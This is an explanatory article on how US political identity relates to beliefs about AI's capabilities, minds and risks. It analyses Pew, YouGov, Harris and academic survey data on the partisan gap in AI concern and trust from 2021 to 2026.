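# How political identity shapes beliefs about AI capabilities, minds and risks

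## Political identity and what surveys can show about it

Political identity is the party or political camp a person feels they belong to. It correlates with many beliefs that do not seem political at first, such as how risky nuclear power or genetically modified food is. AI is a recent addition to these subjects. Most people first encountered it directly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and pollsters now regularly compare Republicans' and Democrats' views of it. The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of each party's supporters who give the same answer. It can be close to zero. For example, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI.

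### Party, ideology and the trouble with one line

Ideology is a person's position on a scale of political views, such as liberal to conservative. It overlaps only partly with party. The polling company Gallup found that 34% of Democrats called themselves moderate in 2024 and 9% called themselves conservative. Gallup also found that Americans who identified with or leaned towards the Democrats outnumbered those on the Republican side by eight percentage points in the last quarter of 2025, but conservatives outnumbered liberals by seven points over the whole year. SSRS's *How Republicans and Democrats See Their Own Ideology and Their Party's* reports that when Pew asked 5,103 adults in April 2026 to place themselves and their party on an 11-point scale, only about a quarter of partisans chose the same point for both.

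Independents also complicate party comparisons. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used Gallup's panel of American workers and counted independents under the party they had last named. They dropped anyone who had only ever answered "independent", which removed 19,333 of 60,062 responses. A "party gap" in such work therefore describes only people who have named a party at some point.

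A single left–right scale also obscures distinct political groups. American libertarians want low taxes, light regulation and few rules about private life, so they side with the right on the economy and often with the left on personal conduct. Averaging their answers puts them in the middle, beside people with no firm views. The populist right also holds views from both sides. In Pew Research Center's 2021 political typology, the group of that name took a hard line on immigration, and 87% of its members called government almost always wasteful. But 87% also thought the economic system unfairly favours powerful interests, and 56% wanted higher taxes on large businesses, according to Pew's *Populist Right*. Pew's 2026 typology used 30 questions to sort the public into nine groups.

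British researchers commonly place people on two political dimensions, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. ("Libertarian" here means the opposite of authoritarian and implies little about views on tax.) In *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked about eight uses of AI and subtracted each person's concern from the benefit they saw, giving a score from −3 to +3. For driverless cars, the most left-wing third and the most right-wing third both scored −0.7. A survey that measured only that dimension would have found no political difference, but libertarians scored −0.4 and authoritarians −0.9. For facial recognition by the police, authoritarians were more positive, scoring 1.6 to libertarians' 0.7.

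### Able, conscious, dangerous

Beliefs about AI also need to be separated into three kinds. A capability judgment is a belief about what AI can do now or will be able to do. Mind perception is how far a person attributes thinking, feelings or consciousness to an AI. Perceived threat is how far a person expects AI to harm them, their country or future people. For example, a bookkeeper might think software will do her whole job within three years, be sure that it feels nothing, and expect to be out of work. Her beliefs are high on capability and threat but low on mind. Her brother might think chatbots blunder too often to replace anyone, but be more frightened than she is because he expects the benefits office to trust them anyway.

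Moral consideration, or how far a person thinks an AI's own interests should count, is another separate judgment. Someone who doubts that any machine can suffer may still want people to treat machines with care, in case that doubt is wrong. None of these beliefs determines salience, which is how high an issue ranks among a voter's concerns, so a person who fears AI may still vote based on food prices.

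### How to read a party gap

Bloom and Makridis found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in the last quarter of 2025. The gap is 5.3 percentage points. It is also accurate to say that Democrats were 24% more likely to be frequent users, which makes the difference sound larger.

Chance also produces gaps. For a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin of error on a share near one half is roughly 98 divided by the square root of *n*, in percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people therefore has a margin of about 3 points. If 350 of them are Republicans and 350 are Democrats, the margin is about 5 points for each party and over 7 for the gap between them, so a five-point party gap may be due to chance. Sippy and colleagues compared thirds of about 1,080 people each, so their margin on a gap was about 4 points. They found that 55% of the right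 and 49% of the left expected AI to speed up decisions on welfare eligibility, a six-point gap that exceeds the margin. The two-point gap on mental health chatbots, of which 50% of the right and 52% of the left expected the same, is within it.

The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two things move together, from −1 through 0 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one that the other statistically accounts for, though it need not cause it. An *r* of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation. With several predictors, researchers report the same share as R². Sippy and colleagues combined both political scales with ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, and got an R² (adjusted for the number of predictors) of 0.16 for police facial recognition and 0.01 for mental health chatbots. Even for facial recognition, where politics matters most, these traits leave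 84% of the variation between individuals unexplained. Authoritarians and libertarians disagree about facial recognition on average, but each group includes many people who think like the other.

### Why politics and beliefs about AI might go together

The oldest explanation is cultural worldview. In the early 1980s the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people fear the dangers that threaten the kind of society they favour. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, and his colleagues later turned this idea into survey questions on individualism (people should look after themselves without interference) and egalitarianism (society should reduce inequalities of wealth, race, sex and power). Researchers used these questions to explain disputes over guns and global warming.

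O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, applied the method to AI. They surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021, before ChatGPT, and added general risk aversion and "techno-skepticism" to the two older values. When they let the four values affect attitudes directly, the R² for support for government regulation rose from 0.08 to 0.20. That is a real gain, but one of the techno-skepticism items, "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies", is close to the attitude it is meant to explain. Egalitarians are usually wary of new technology, but in this survey they were more favourable to AI. Conservatives were warier than liberals of using AI in general, but keener on using it for predicting crime and for weapons, and less willing to have government regulate it.

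Worldviews change slowly, so a theory based on them has trouble explaining rapid changes in opinion. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans took over the White House between the two polls. The timing fits cue-taking, in which people adopt a view because their own side's leaders hold it or reject it because the other side's leaders do. But AI also advanced quickly over those two years, so the timing does not prove that cue-taking caused the change.

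Experiments can give better evidence of cause than timing can. They choose at random who receives a message, so the groups are alike on average and any later difference comes from the message or from chance. Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative policy statements, so Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, showed people one or the other. Strong Republicans, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were among those most likely to follow him in either direction. People also follow their party when no famous politician is named. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* credits Hill and Huber with finding that people who learn how the parties split on a vote in Congress shift towards their own side.

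None of this evidence was about AI, where the evidence for cue-taking is thinner. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more willing than other parties' supporters to back moderation of what AI systems produce. The researchers thought party leaders' rhetoric had helped shape these views. But the Greens may equally attract people who already wanted such limits, and a correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations. Cue-taking also requires leaders who disagree. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 American state legislators and looked for what makes AI policy partisan. The triggers they proposed included rival definitions of the problem and the choice of which policy subsystem (the officials and interest groups around an issue) handles a bill.

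Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that protects a view or group one is already attached to. It is easily confused with cue-taking, but researchers can test for it by giving everyone identical evidence and checking whether partisans judge it sound when it suits their side and flawed when it does not. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues looked for motivated reasoning based on profession rather than party among 425 master's students who had taken an AI course, most of whom worked in technology. The students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did on a five-point scale, as one would expect if they were defending their profession. But they rated recommendation systems, a large business for the industry, 0.16 points lower than the public did. The researchers called the evidence mixed.

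Political identity may also shape views on AI policy through trust in institutions. Two people who are equally worried about AI may want different policies because only one trusts the government to handle it. Pew found Republicans and Democrats similarly concerned about AI but far apart on whether they trusted the United States to regulate it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) gives reason to doubt this explanation. In its survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, support for regulating AI rose with perceived risk, but neither trust in government nor left–right ideology predicted it. However, that estimate pools countries as different as China, Brazil and the United States, so the average could hide a strong link in one of them.

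Partisans may also differ over AI because they use it to different degrees, or because it brings them different risks and benefits at work. The standard way to test this is regression with controls, which estimates how much two groups would differ if they were alike on other listed traits. In the data Bloom and Makridis pooled from 2024 and 2025, Democrats were 4.8 points more likely than Republicans to use AI often at work. But 57% of the Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans. When the economists controlled for education, the gap shrank to 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When they included occupation, industry and other personal traits, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to use AI often at work. The original gap seems to have reflected differences in education and type of job.

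Controls can also mislead in the other direction. If politics influences who goes to college or which jobs people choose, holding education and occupation constant removes part of the effect being measured. Beliefs about AI don't have to follow from how much people use it. In a revised version of their paper, Bloom and Makridis report that a 4.2-point party gap in expected job loss had opened by early 2026, and that education and occupation did not account for it. Economic interest explains opinions on regulation poorly. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that people who expected to gain from AI were much more supportive of its use, but this expectation made little difference to their views on governing it.

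The best evidence would come from following the same people through a change of government, while experiments reveal leaders' positions on AI to some of them at random. Researchers cannot assign people a party at random, but they can vary which identity a person has in mind. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered such a trial in August 2026. Participants reflect on their economic group, their cultural group or neither, and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. With 600 to 800 participants, the trial can reliably detect a difference between identity groups in how they respond only if it is at least about half a standard deviation (the typical distance of answers from their average). That would be a large effect for a short reflection exercise, so a null result would not rule out smaller ones.

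### Wording and panels

Survey answers depend on the question. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked whether AI should be "carefully managed" and whether it should be "regulated by the government", and public support was clearly higher for the first. Neither question shows what people think of pre-emption, in which a national law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Answers also depend on what people read beforehand. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive or a negative account of AI's environmental effects, and the positive one lowered support for regulation. It therefore helps to know who commissioned a poll. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank with its own stake in the argument, objected that Blue Rose Research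 had run an AI survey to find out which messages win support for Democrats.

Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on what they are asked. Many studies of AI and minds recruit through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares 1,510 Americans from Prolific with 1,099 recruited through Ipsos and similar panels to match the census. In late 2024, both groups took the AIMS survey of attitudes to AI minds, which the researchers' organisation, the Sentience Institute, has run since 2021. The Prolific sample used the platform's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas on age, sex, race and political affiliation.

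| | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average politics (1 = very liberal, 5 = very conservative) | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Believes sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Believes sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. The nine-point difference on the ban is well beyond chance, since the samples had effective sizes of 1,023 and 1,269 people after weighting, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference. Prolific participants also attributed less mind to AI, felt less moral concern for it and saw it as less of a threat.

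Pauketat and colleagues found that differences in politics, age and experience of AI mostly did not account for the gaps between Prolific's members and the general public. Politics explained 5% of the gap in mind perception. It explained under 2% of the gap in moral concern, and all the measured traits together explained about 4%. Some traits predicted a gap in the opposite direction. For example, people with more exposure to AI tend to show more moral concern, but Prolific's members had more exposure and less concern. Most of the difference comes from something the survey did not measure, so reweighting by party will not make Prolific's answers match the country's. An experiment on Prolific can still show that a message changed minds there, because participants are randomly assigned to see it. It does not show how far the same message would move the general public, which is more religious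 and less used to AI.

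## How the party gap on AI closed and reversed in the United States, 2021–2026

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited. By mid-2025 that gap had closed, and Democrats have been more wary on most of the questions pollsters have asked since then.

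### Concern, year by year

According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 37% of U.S. adults overall were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 38% were in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023, when ChatGPT had become widely known, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, with the latest reading, in June 2026, at 52%.

The parties moved a good deal during those flat years. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The Republican share was 50% in June 2025, nine points lower than in 2023, when it must have been about 59%. (Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.) Tech Brew (2025), a technology news site, put the Republican lead in concern at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, but based on Pew's figures, it was 13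 points in 2023.

From 2021 to 2023, both parties became more worried by similar amounts, so the gap hardly changed. It closed between 2023 and 2025, when Democrats' concern rose by five points and Republicans' fell by nine. Nearly two-thirds of the closing came from Republicans becoming less worried.

Changes in concern by age could explain at most part of the shift in the party gap. Younger voters lean Democratic, and between 2023 and 2025 concern rose from 42% to 47% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 52% among those aged 50 to 64. But even if every Democrat had been under 30 and every Republican between 50 and 64, these changes would account for only 12 of the 14 points by which the party gap moved. Both parties include people of all ages, so the true contribution must be much smaller.

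Even when Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about AI in general, Democrats were more likely to expect some specific harms. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, based on 2025 polling by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), reports that 37% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good to the environment. Democrats were also six points more likely to expect harm to the economy and seven points more likely to expect harm to themselves. By February 2026, they were also more likely to expect harm to society as a whole. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's survey of 5,119 adults, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, a gap with a margin of error of about three points.

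### Confidence in government and companies

Pew has twice asked people how much confidence they have in the US government to regulate AI effectively and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. It asked in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and in February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares who had little or no confidence. These appear below beside the two most recent results by party for the concern question.

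| Question | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Warier party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 |
| | June 2025 | 50% | 51% | Level |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | August 2024 | 70% | 54% | Republicans, by 16 |
| | February 2026 | 61% | 74% | Democrats, by 13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | August 2024 | 60% | 59% | Level |
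| | February 2026 | 53% | 65% | Democrats, by 12 |

The party gap on government swung by 29 points, mostly because Democrats changed their views. The gap on companies swung by 13 points, with the two parties contributing about equally. Their shifts offset each other, so the national share with little confidence in companies was 59% both times.

A Pew survey in March 2025 asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI well. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU. Among Democrats, 36% trusted the United States and 54% trusted the EU. Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

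Democrats therefore did not distrust regulators in general, which suggests that they objected to the people running the federal government. But the EU also has a broad AI law, so Democrats who wanted strict rules had a reason to prefer the EU as a regulator whoever was president.

### The Axios Harris Poll 100

The news site Axios and the polling firm Harris publish an annual ranking of the reputations of America's 100 most visible companies. For the 2026 edition, published on 19 May, Harris surveyed 18,523 people between 13 February and 3 March. Each person rated two or three companies they knew on qualities such as trust and character, and Harris combined these ratings into a single score per company. A party gap in this poll is therefore a difference in average scores, not in the percentage of people who hold a view.

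Republicans rated OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios also reported widening party gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) puts the average party gap among the ten best-rated companies at 2.3 points. Nvidia ranked fourth despite its widening gap.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a gap of 1 point and ranked 15th, while OpenAI ranked 68th. The Washington Times (2026), a conservative daily, reported that 2026 was Anthropic's first year in the poll, so its gap can't be compared with earlier years.

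These scores are less precise than Pew's percentages. About 325 people rate each company, perhaps 140 from each party. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, which is a guess, the margin of error on a party gap is nearly 5 points. OpenAI's 12-point gap is well above that. Anthropic's true gap could be 4 or 5 points in either direction.

Harris also changed its formula in 2026. According to Axios (2026), it dropped items on growth, innovation, values and good causes and added one on relevance. Scores under the new formula differ from those under the old one by 0.1 points on average. This suggests the change had little effect on the ranking, but an average over many companies could hide a larger effect on how Democrats and Republicans score one of them.

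Harris also asked about AI in general, and 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their view of it had become more positive in the past year. The Washington Times wrote that Democrats now have almost no favourable view of AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with a third of them seeing AI itself more positively.

### Polls since May 2026

The gap has not closed since then, and on some questions it is much wider than any gap in Pew's series. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll from 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. In July, YouGov found that the share saying AI is advancing too quickly was 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

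Yet the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported in July that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society, and its researchers called the issue relatively nonpartisan. This is compatible with YouGov's result because Wisconsin's measure counts everyone from mildly uneasy to alarmed, while YouGov's counts only the alarmed. Most Republicans and Democrats agree that AI is risky, but Democrats are far more likely to think the risk is grave.

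### Do views of AI follow the White House?

The best-known explanation for the reversal is that people judge AI partly by who is president. A president's supporters trust his government and favor the projects he backs, while his opponents do the opposite. Trump returned to office in January 2025, promoted AI as a source of national strength and reversed earlier federal oversight. On this account, his actions made Republicans less worried about AI and Democrats more worried. The Harris Poll (2026) attributes Republicans' trust in AI companies partly to the administration's embrace of the technology.

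Pew's question about government fits this account best. Both parties moved in the predicted direction, and by more than on any other question in the series. The timing also fits. Republicans were the more doubtful party by 16 points in August 2024, but Democrats were more doubtful by 18 points in March 2025 and by 13 in February 2026. The March survey asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI, not whether they had confidence in the government, so its levels cannot be compared with the others. But the share expressing doubt was about 20 points lower in March 2025 than in February 2026 for both parties (38% against 61% for Republicans, 56% against 74% for Democrats). If the wording affected both parties about equally, the gaps can still be compared. In that case, most of the flip happened within about two months of the inauguration, which is too fast for a gradual change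 of opinion about the technology.

The shift in confidence could be a fair response to a change in policy or a partisan reflex, and answers to Pew's question don't show which. "The U.S. government" meant Biden's officials in 2024 and Trump's in 2026. A Democrat who wants strict rules had good reason to lose confidence when the new administration loosened them, and a Republican who thinks effective regulation means light regulation had reason to gain some.

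The change of president explains concern about AI in daily life much less well. Democrats' concern rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025, but 15 of those points came by 2023, while a Democrat was president. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 56% in 2024, before Trump returned, though a three-point change could be chance. It then fell to 52% in 2025. The change of president may have sped up the Republican decline, but it came too late to explain most of the rise among Democrats.

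### Trump's endorsement

A narrower version of the argument is that Republicans' views shifted because Trump personally backs AI. If so, his most devoted supporters should have moved furthest. A news story from May, *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), offers some support. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 42% of those who identified with his MAGA movement expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 51% of the rest. But the two groups may differ in other ways, such as age or occupation, and some voters may have dropped the MAGA label because they disliked what Trump was doing, on AI or anything else.

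Trump has had less success in persuading his voters to support his policy. Only 13% of them wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three-quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to follow. They were evenly divided on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, with 42% on each side.

Taking cues also requires people to know where the parties stand, and in early 2026 many did not. *Poll: Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits* (Smith, 2026) reported an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 33% of Republicans felt positive about AI and 33% felt negative, while Democrats were more negative than positive. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that 20% of voters in the same survey thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19% thought Democrats would, 33% thought both parties were inadequate, and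 24% saw little difference between them.

In the NBC survey, 26% of independents viewed AI positively and 48% negatively, close to the 26% and 46% for all voters. Republicans were much warmer than that average, so Democrats must have been colder than independents. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, found a different order, with net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable) of +17 among Republicans, +2 among Democrats and −8 among independents. Independents have no party leader to follow. If their views show what Americans think of AI without a leader's influence, both polls fit the idea that Trump has pulled Republicans above that level. But Democrats were below independents in the NBC survey and above them in Navigator's, so the polls cannot show that opposition to Trump has pushed Democrats below it.

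### Differing use

Gottfried and colleagues' figures count against the explanation that Republicans came to find AI less frightening by using it more. In February 2026, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots. More Democrats than Republicans had heard a lot about AI (53% to 45%), and people who had heard a lot were more likely than those who had heard a little to expect it to have a positive effect on society (20% to 13%). If familiarity explained the party gap, Democrats should be the more hopeful party.

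Democrats have consistently used AI at work more than Republicans have. Bloom and Makridis found that 13.2% of Democrats and 9.6% of Republicans used AI at least weekly in their jobs in the second quarter of 2024, rising to 21.4% and 15.5% a year later. Democrats' lead grew while they lost confidence in AI's developers and regulators. Using AI at work could still matter if it makes people fear for their jobs, but then the explanation is that fear, and use only leads to it.

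### Dislike of particular executives

Democrats may object more to the men who run AI companies than to AI itself. John Gerzema, the chief executive of Harris, told Axios that Americans were dividing over whether AI is "a benefactor or a 'broligarchy'", a word for rule by rich technology executives. The best evidence for this view is that the party gaps for OpenAI and Anthropic differ, even though the two companies make similar products. A general dislike of chatbots should have produced similar gaps.

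But politics could have produced the same contrast. Anthropic refused to let the government use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Republicans who follow Trump could have rated Anthropic lower as a result, and Democrats who oppose him could have rated it higher. Either response would give Anthropic a smaller Republican lead than other AI companies have. Harris had collected its ratings by 3 March, so some people may have rated the company before they heard about the dispute.

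Feelings about executives also cannot explain the 29-point swing on government regulation, unless Democrats think those executives now control the regulators, as some may. Several technology chief executives attended Trump's inauguration, which makes it hard to separate dislike of them from dislike of him. A pollster could separate the two by describing the same AI product to everyone and randomly varying whose company makes it. The Harris scores do not distinguish opinions of an executive from opinions of the company's products, history or disputes with the government.

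### What repeated surveys cannot separate

Trump took office for the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group of Americans who remained under the old administration. At about the same time, chatbots improved, AI executives predicted large job losses, and the public grew worried about data centres and energy prices. Democrats may have reacted more strongly to these changes because they already cared more about the environment or concentrated wealth. In that case, some of the shift would have happened under a Democratic president too.

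The gap can also narrow or reverse without anyone changing their mind about AI, if people who like AI move from the Democrats to the Republicans. Switching alone is not a credible explanation for the rise from 54% to 74% in the share of Democrats who lack confidence in government. At least a fifth of the party's supporters would have had to leave and be replaced, even if every leaver was confident and every newcomer was not. But switching could account for part of the five-point rise in Democrats' concern between 2023 and 2025. Replacing a twentieth of supporters would be enough to produce the whole rise if every leaver was unconcerned and every newcomer concerned.

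The next change of party in the White House will allow a better test, particularly if Pew repeats its question about the EU, because American elections do not change who governs the EU. If Democrats regain confidence in the US government and Republicans lose it, while their views of the EU are the same as in March 2025, the change of president is probably the cause. If their views of the EU also shift, partisans will have changed their minds about regulation itself.

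## Who says AI can think: a YouGov poll of July 2026

From 16 to 20 July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 US adult citizens how well AI thinks compared with various people. The answers show how able each party's supporters think AI is, which trends in concern and trust do not. YouGov drew the sample from its opt-in panel, whose members sign up to answer surveys, and weighted the answers to match the population on age, race, education, past vote and other traits. The margin of error for the whole sample is about 4 points.

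A third of respondents (33%) said AI currently thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The table gives net scores for this and other comparisons, calculated as the share who said AI thinks better minus the share who said worse.

| AI compared with | Net score |
|---|---|
| The average toddler | +45 |
| The average elementary school student | +40 |
| Joe Biden | +34 |
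| Donald Trump | +33 |
| The average high school student | +27 |
| JD Vance | +24 |
| Kamala Harris | +23 |
| Republicans | +15 |
| Democrats | +13 |
| Barack Obama | +10 |
| The average person | +4 |
| The average computer programmer | +2 |
| The average college professor | +1 |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist | −4 |

A net score has a wider margin of error than a single share, because a sample that happens to include too many people who give one answer usually includes too few who give the other. The average person's score of +4 has a margin of about 6 points, so it is compatible with an even split. The scores for programmers, professors and Tyson are also compatible with an even split.

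The word "think" is ambiguous. Some critics on the left argue that AI only predicts the next word. Someone who agrees might answer "worse" because they deny that it thinks at all, even if they expect it to get more answers right than they would. YouGov also asked about three kinds of reasoning, which avoids some of this ambiguity. Respondents rated AI highest on questions that need factual knowledge (44% better, 18% worse). Opinion was closer on complex reasoning (33% better, 28% worse), and more people rated AI worse than better on creativity (37% to 25%).

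### Rating the person in the comparison

More than half of respondents (52%) said AI thinks better than Trump, and 19% said worse. For Biden, the shares were 51% and 17%. AI's net lead was larger over both presidents than over the average high school student. Some respondents may have meant their answers literally, but others may have wanted to insult a politician.

The party pattern supports the second reading. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate AI above most of the public figures on the list, but Democrats were more likely to rate it above Trump, Vance and Elon Musk, all of whom are associated with the Republican side. On balance, Republicans placed every figure except Musk below AI, while Democrats placed every figure except Obama, Tyson and Bill Gates below it. If respondents had judged only the AI, the party with the higher opinion of it should have been more likely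 to rate it above every figure.

The scores for the two parties' members also don't reflect a consistent judgment of AI. AI led the average person by 4 points, but led Democrats by 13 and Republicans by 15. Most Americans belong to or lean towards one of those parties, so the average person cannot be much cleverer than the members of both. This is probably because partisans marked down their opponents. According to YouGov, people were harsher about the other party's intelligence than generous about their own side's.

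In a separate poll in autumn 2025, YouGov asked 2,280 adults whether various political figures had above-average or below-average IQs. Obama's net rating was +43, Trump's was −1 and Biden's was −10. In the July 2026 poll, AI's lead was smallest over Obama and largest over Biden, with its lead over Trump nearly as large. This is the order one would expect if respondents were judging the politicians, though three people are too few to measure how closely the ratings match. Trump and Harris divided the parties most in the IQ poll.

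The two judgments can in principle be separated. The party difference in a comparison is roughly the difference in how the parties rate AI, minus the difference in how they rate the person. Suppose Republicans rate AI's thinking 5 points higher than Democrats do on a 100-point scale, and rate Harris 30 points lower and Trump 30 points higher. Republicans will then favour AI over Harris by 35 points more than Democrats do (5 + 30), and AI over Trump by 25 points less (5 − 30). The average of +35 and −25 is +5, the difference over AI itself. This works only if the parties disagree about Harris and Trump by the same amount.

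Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to rate AI above Ken Jennings, a champion of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Because Jennings is outside politics, this suggests that Republicans do think somewhat more highly of AI. The comparison with Tyson is less useful. Bloom and Makridis note that Republicans trust scientists much less than Democrats do, and this could lead them to rate AI higher when it is compared with a scientist.

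### How large a party gap the poll could detect

YouGov's article on the poll describes the direction of these party differences but gives no percentages for each party. YouGov weighted its sample to be 31% Democratic and 33% Republican, or about 344 Democrats and 366 Republicans. The usual rule for the margin of error (98 divided by the square root of the group's size) gives 5.3 points for the Democrats and 5.1 points for the Republicans. The margin on the gap between them is the square root of 5.3² + 5.1², or 7.4 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for a gap larger than that.

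Weighting widens this margin, because counting some respondents more than others makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. An unweighted sample of 1,110 would have a margin of error of 2.9 points, but YouGov gives 4.0, which is 1.36 times as large. Multiplying the 7.4-point margin on the party gap by 1.36 gives about 10 points.

A true gap of 10 points would pass that threshold only about half the time, because chance would push the measured gap below 10 as often as above it. A gap would have to be about 14 points for the poll to detect it four times out of five. The margin is smaller for shares far from one half (about 8 points for shares near a fifth) and larger for net scores. The poll could easily have picked up the difference in the parties' feelings about Trump but missed a five-point difference over AI.

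### Ratings task by task

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,122 adult citizens in August 2025, asked people to compare AI with professionals at ten tasks, without mentioning a politician. The table combines "much better" with "somewhat better", and "much worse" with "somewhat worse".

| Task | AI better now: Rep. | AI better now: Dem. | AI worse now: Rep. | AI worse now: Dem. |
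|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 42% | 16% | 25% |
| Creating software | 35% | 28% | 21% | 29% |
| Creating visual art | 25% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Writing news articles | 24% | 18% | 36% | 49% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 20% | 41% | 45% |
| Driving cars | 20% | 18% | 53% | 54% |
| Writing TV scripts | 18% | 13% | 38% | 53% |
| Providing customer service | 18% | 14% | 47% | 51% |
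| Conducting therapy | 12% | 11% | 57% | 58% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 28% | 35% | 41% |

On nine of the ten tasks, Republicans were more likely to say AI was better, but only by 1 to 7 points, and the margin of error on a party gap in this poll is about 10 points. The nine gaps are not independent evidence, because the same people answered all ten questions. If the sample happened to include too many AI enthusiasts among its Republicans, that could have raised the Republican figure on every task.

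The gaps in the "worse" columns are larger, and three exceed the margin, all for creative or media work: TV scripts (15 points), news articles (13) and visual art (11). On TV scripts, though, much of the gap is because more Republicans (22%) than Democrats (12%) were unsure.

Democrats may also have been expressing disapproval of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey series, found in February and March 2026 that 49% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the creative arts. Someone who thinks AI will harm writers has a reason to call its scripts bad. The parties agreed on medical research, where 57% of each expected a positive effect. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to expect AI to improve government services (31% to 18%), and answers to that question probably depend on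 who runs the government.

In August 2025, YouGov also asked respondents how AI would compare with professionals in ten years. Half of Republicans and 43% of Democrats expected AI to be better at creating software. Both figures were 15 points above the share of the same party who thought AI was already better, so the parties expected about the same progress from different starting points. For medical diagnosis, the rise was 14 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans. In both parties, 42% expected AI to be better at predicting the stock market. Democrats were slightly more likely to expect AI to surpass people at making complex ethical decisions (18% to 14%).

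How much people like AI in general does not seem to explain these ratings. In that August 2025 poll, 35% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans expected AI to have positive effects on society, yet Republicans tended to rate its abilities higher. By July 2026, YouGov found that Republicans were also more optimistic about its effects.

Over time, however, people's judgments of AI's capabilities may follow their feelings about it. Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI had cooled after improving for two years. On several tasks, people had also moved from saying that AI does better than people to saying that it does about as well. AI systems improved over the same period, so their performance doesn't easily explain the change. Homework help was the only task on which the share saying AI does better than people rose from the previous year, from 26% to 29%.

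### Does using AI explain the difference?

Republicans might instead think more highly of AI because they have more experience of it. In YouGov's July poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI, and people who said they used it a lot rated it higher on all three kinds of reasoning than people who rarely or never used it.

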